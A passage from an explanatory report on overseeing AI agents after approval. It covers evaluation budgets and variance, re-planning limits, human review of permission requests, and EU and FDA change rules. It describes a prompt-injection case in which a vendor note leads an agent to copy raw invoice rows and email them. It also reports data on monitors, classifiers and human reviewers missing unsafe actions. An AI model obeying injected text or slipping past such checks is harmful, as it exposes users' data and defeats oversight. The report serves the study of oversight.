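| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

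The software benchmarks already had large budgets, which may explain their small gains. HealthBench's budget was not large, yet increasing it 625-fold added almost nothing to the score. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so the reported scores are higher than a user would see.

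The most important result for safety testing is that newer models scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate what a new model could do in a longer run. On a set of computer-security puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A modest change in budget can determine whether an agent succeeds. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent that built circuit simulations passed 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, and 32 of 62 with twice that limit. At the lower limit, it typically ran out of tokens before writing anything.

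The same change can affect two models very differently. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task as passed only if an agent succeeds in all three attempts. Raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 57.8% and 61.5% at every setting. A developer who raised the budget after approval could not know how it had affected their agent without testing again.

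*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget hardly improved one model's success on a security benchmark. However, it estimated this by cutting off recorded runs at lower limits, so the agent could not plan for a smaller budget.

Results also vary when nothing in the setup changes. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, but the agent passed just 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. An overseer could have predicted the average score closely, but not whether the agent would pass any of those 16 scenarios on a given attempt.

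*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly with several models. The steadiest model's results varied between runs on 18% of the tasks, and the least steady model's varied on 46%. In a larger set of 87 tasks, one agent passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 on all five. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agent setups and found that differences between repeated runs of the same setup accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, more than all the differences between setups.

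One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row only about a third of the time. Fixing the random seed would remove only some of this variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates randomness from ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plans. Users could reduce the ambiguity by writing clearer requests.

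A developer who wanted 300 runs for every combination of three budgets and four sets of tools would need 3,600 runs. Testing one combination and deploying the agent only with that one would take 300. The agent then could not think for longer about an unusually hard case, and the test would still not cover inputs unlike those it included.

### Limits on re-planning and what they cost

Overseers can also restrict re-planning so that they have less to predict. They might limit how far a new plan may depart from the approved one. Game programs do this by penalising changes in action probabilities, and the overseers of a travel agent could count changed steps. If they allowed three, the agent could make the earlier two-step repair to the Lyon itinerary but could not switch to the better itinerary, which changed eight. The company would lose that improvement, and the limit would not reliably prevent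 harm, since sending a payment to the wrong account changes only one step.

A list of permitted actions restricts harm more directly, and ordinary software can enforce it however often the agent re-plans. But permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, as with the file assistant that could search for files and move them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. When the agent asks to email the report to the auditor, the request passes because the list permits both the email tool and the recipient.

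Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that, like CaMeL, tracks where data came from, so it can connect the report to the raw rows. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Developers have to connect every tool to the monitor for this to work. They also have to define which calculations make data safe to send, because even a file of harmless totals comes from the raw rows.

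Users may also make their lists too broad to provide much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of its coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, and such programs can do almost anything on the computer.

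Overseers can also let the agent go beyond its approved plan if a person agrees. They then have to decide which changes are important enough to need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a checkpoint before actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. The agent booking the trip to Lyon could change trains without asking as long as the employee arrived by ten and the trip cost less than €300.

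Each approval request takes up someone's time, and a booking agent may lose the last seat while it waits for a reply. Checking during a task can still be quicker than checking only at the end, because a person can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), checking during the task cut the time 48 participants needed by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it.

Engineers of physical machines can use a simpler controller as a fallback. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

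Suppose a warehouse robot never moves faster than 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At top speed, it needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start the brakes when an obstacle is within 2.2 metres. The engineers have to verify only the monitor and the braking program, and can replace the planner without repeating the proof. However, the robot has to brake near shelves that the planner could have steered around safely. The proof also depends on the brakes working as assumed, which they may not do on a wet floor.

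Few language-model agents have a comparable fallback. Stopping is not always safe. If the agent has cancelled the old train ticket but not yet bought a new one, stopping leaves the employee without a ticket. The agent could keep stopping safe by buying the new ticket first, at the risk of paying for both.

Developers often use a person as the fallback instead. In the mode that Anthropic made the default for its coding agent in August 2026, an automated classifier reviews each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The safety of this arrangement depends on how carefully the user checks those requests.

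### How well people review actions and plans

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for permission to run them. The 1,053 paid testers did not know what the study was measuring, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in a session. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

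The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. In a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's security claims and points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

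Reviews of real code show a similar decline in attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Some may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually acceptable, but that would not help them catch the exceptions.

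More information helps reviewers but slows them down. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
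| The same information, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Compared with the short description, the summary of consequences more than halved unsafe approvals and about doubled the time per decision. Its advantage over the log was 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but this is less certain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the summary, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

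Asking people to decide in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Some approved each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

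The participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter.

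People seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to individual actions. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the rejection rate does not show that users find the mistakes.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans, with 248 participants and six everyday tasks such as making payments and booking trips. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Three of the plans had flaws and three had perfect scores on a five-point scale.

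Editing improved one flawed plan, in which a single step combined two payments. Nobody completed that task correctly without editing the plan, and 10–13% of participants did after editing. But editing lowered the average quality of all three perfect plans. In one of those tasks, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Participants tended to trust the flawed plans, and editing did not bring their trust closer to the plans' actual quality. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding.

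A different task shows why approving a plan may not be enough. The plan was correct, but it left the agent to choose an itinerary, and the agent often chose one that did not match the request. A reviewer could not have found this mistake in the plan. Participants who could correct the agent's actions got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explanations from a language model made people more accurate at judging plans but had little effect on their trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for checking the record of an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues cite it as finding that help with spotting errors can make people overconfident. A displayed plan may also be incomplete,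 because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Legal rules on changes after approval

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new review. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification creates a legally new system, which needs a new assessment.

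Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it at the start and described it in the technical documentation. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), the high-risk obligations for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, after the Digital Omnibus amendments.

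The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices with AI software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, though some other modifications still require one. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Ropes & Gray (2024) describe an earlier final version from December 2024.

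The EU's rules for high-risk AI uses in many sectors and the FDA's plans for medical devices both let developers obtain approval for a range of future changes. In the EU, an unplanned change needs a new assessment only if it affects compliance or the system's purpose. An FDA plan lists particular modifications, and the agency reviews the list before the manufacturer makes any of them.

The EU definition covers the whole system and does not mention a model's weights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that adaptive behaviour is part of the approved design if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it, but that learning after deployment may be a substantial modification if the provider did not do these things. The table applies this reading to an agent that assesses loan applications.

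| Change | Do the weights change? | Likely status under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| It plans each case afresh with the tested tools and budget | No | Not a modification if the provider assessed this behaviour |
| It builds up a memory of past cases that affects later decisions | No | Possibly substantial, unless the provider planned for it |
| Developers add an unplanned tool for searching social media | No | Substantial if it affects compliance |
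| Developers retrain it within limits they documented in advance | Yes | Not substantial |
| The lender starts using it to rank job applicants, which the provider did not plan | No | Substantial, because its purpose has changed |

Re-planning with unchanged weights does not by itself legally count as a change to the system, but unchanged weights do not prove that the system is unchanged. Companies may still argue that they do. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company could alter a model's behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then claim that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

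A provider could describe re-planning so broadly that the description covered almost any behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore recommends treating an agent's runtime state as part of its versioned design, since otherwise nobody can measure how far the agent has changed. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* is stricter about agents that revise their own prompts and tools. It proposes that the provider fix and document the possible edits and the rule for accepting them before deployment. An assessor can then examine the whole range of permitted changes without predicting which ones the agent will make.

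The FDA's plans concern modifications to a device, so a similar distinction probably applies. A device that uses its authorised software to compute a new recommendation for each patient is doing what the FDA approved. If the manufacturer gives it a new tool or rewrites its instructions, the software has changed, and the manufacturer has to check whether the plan covers the change or it needs a new application. American developers of agents outside medicine have less guidance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, which concerns lending, reports that US supervisors have no template for controlling changes in agentic systems.
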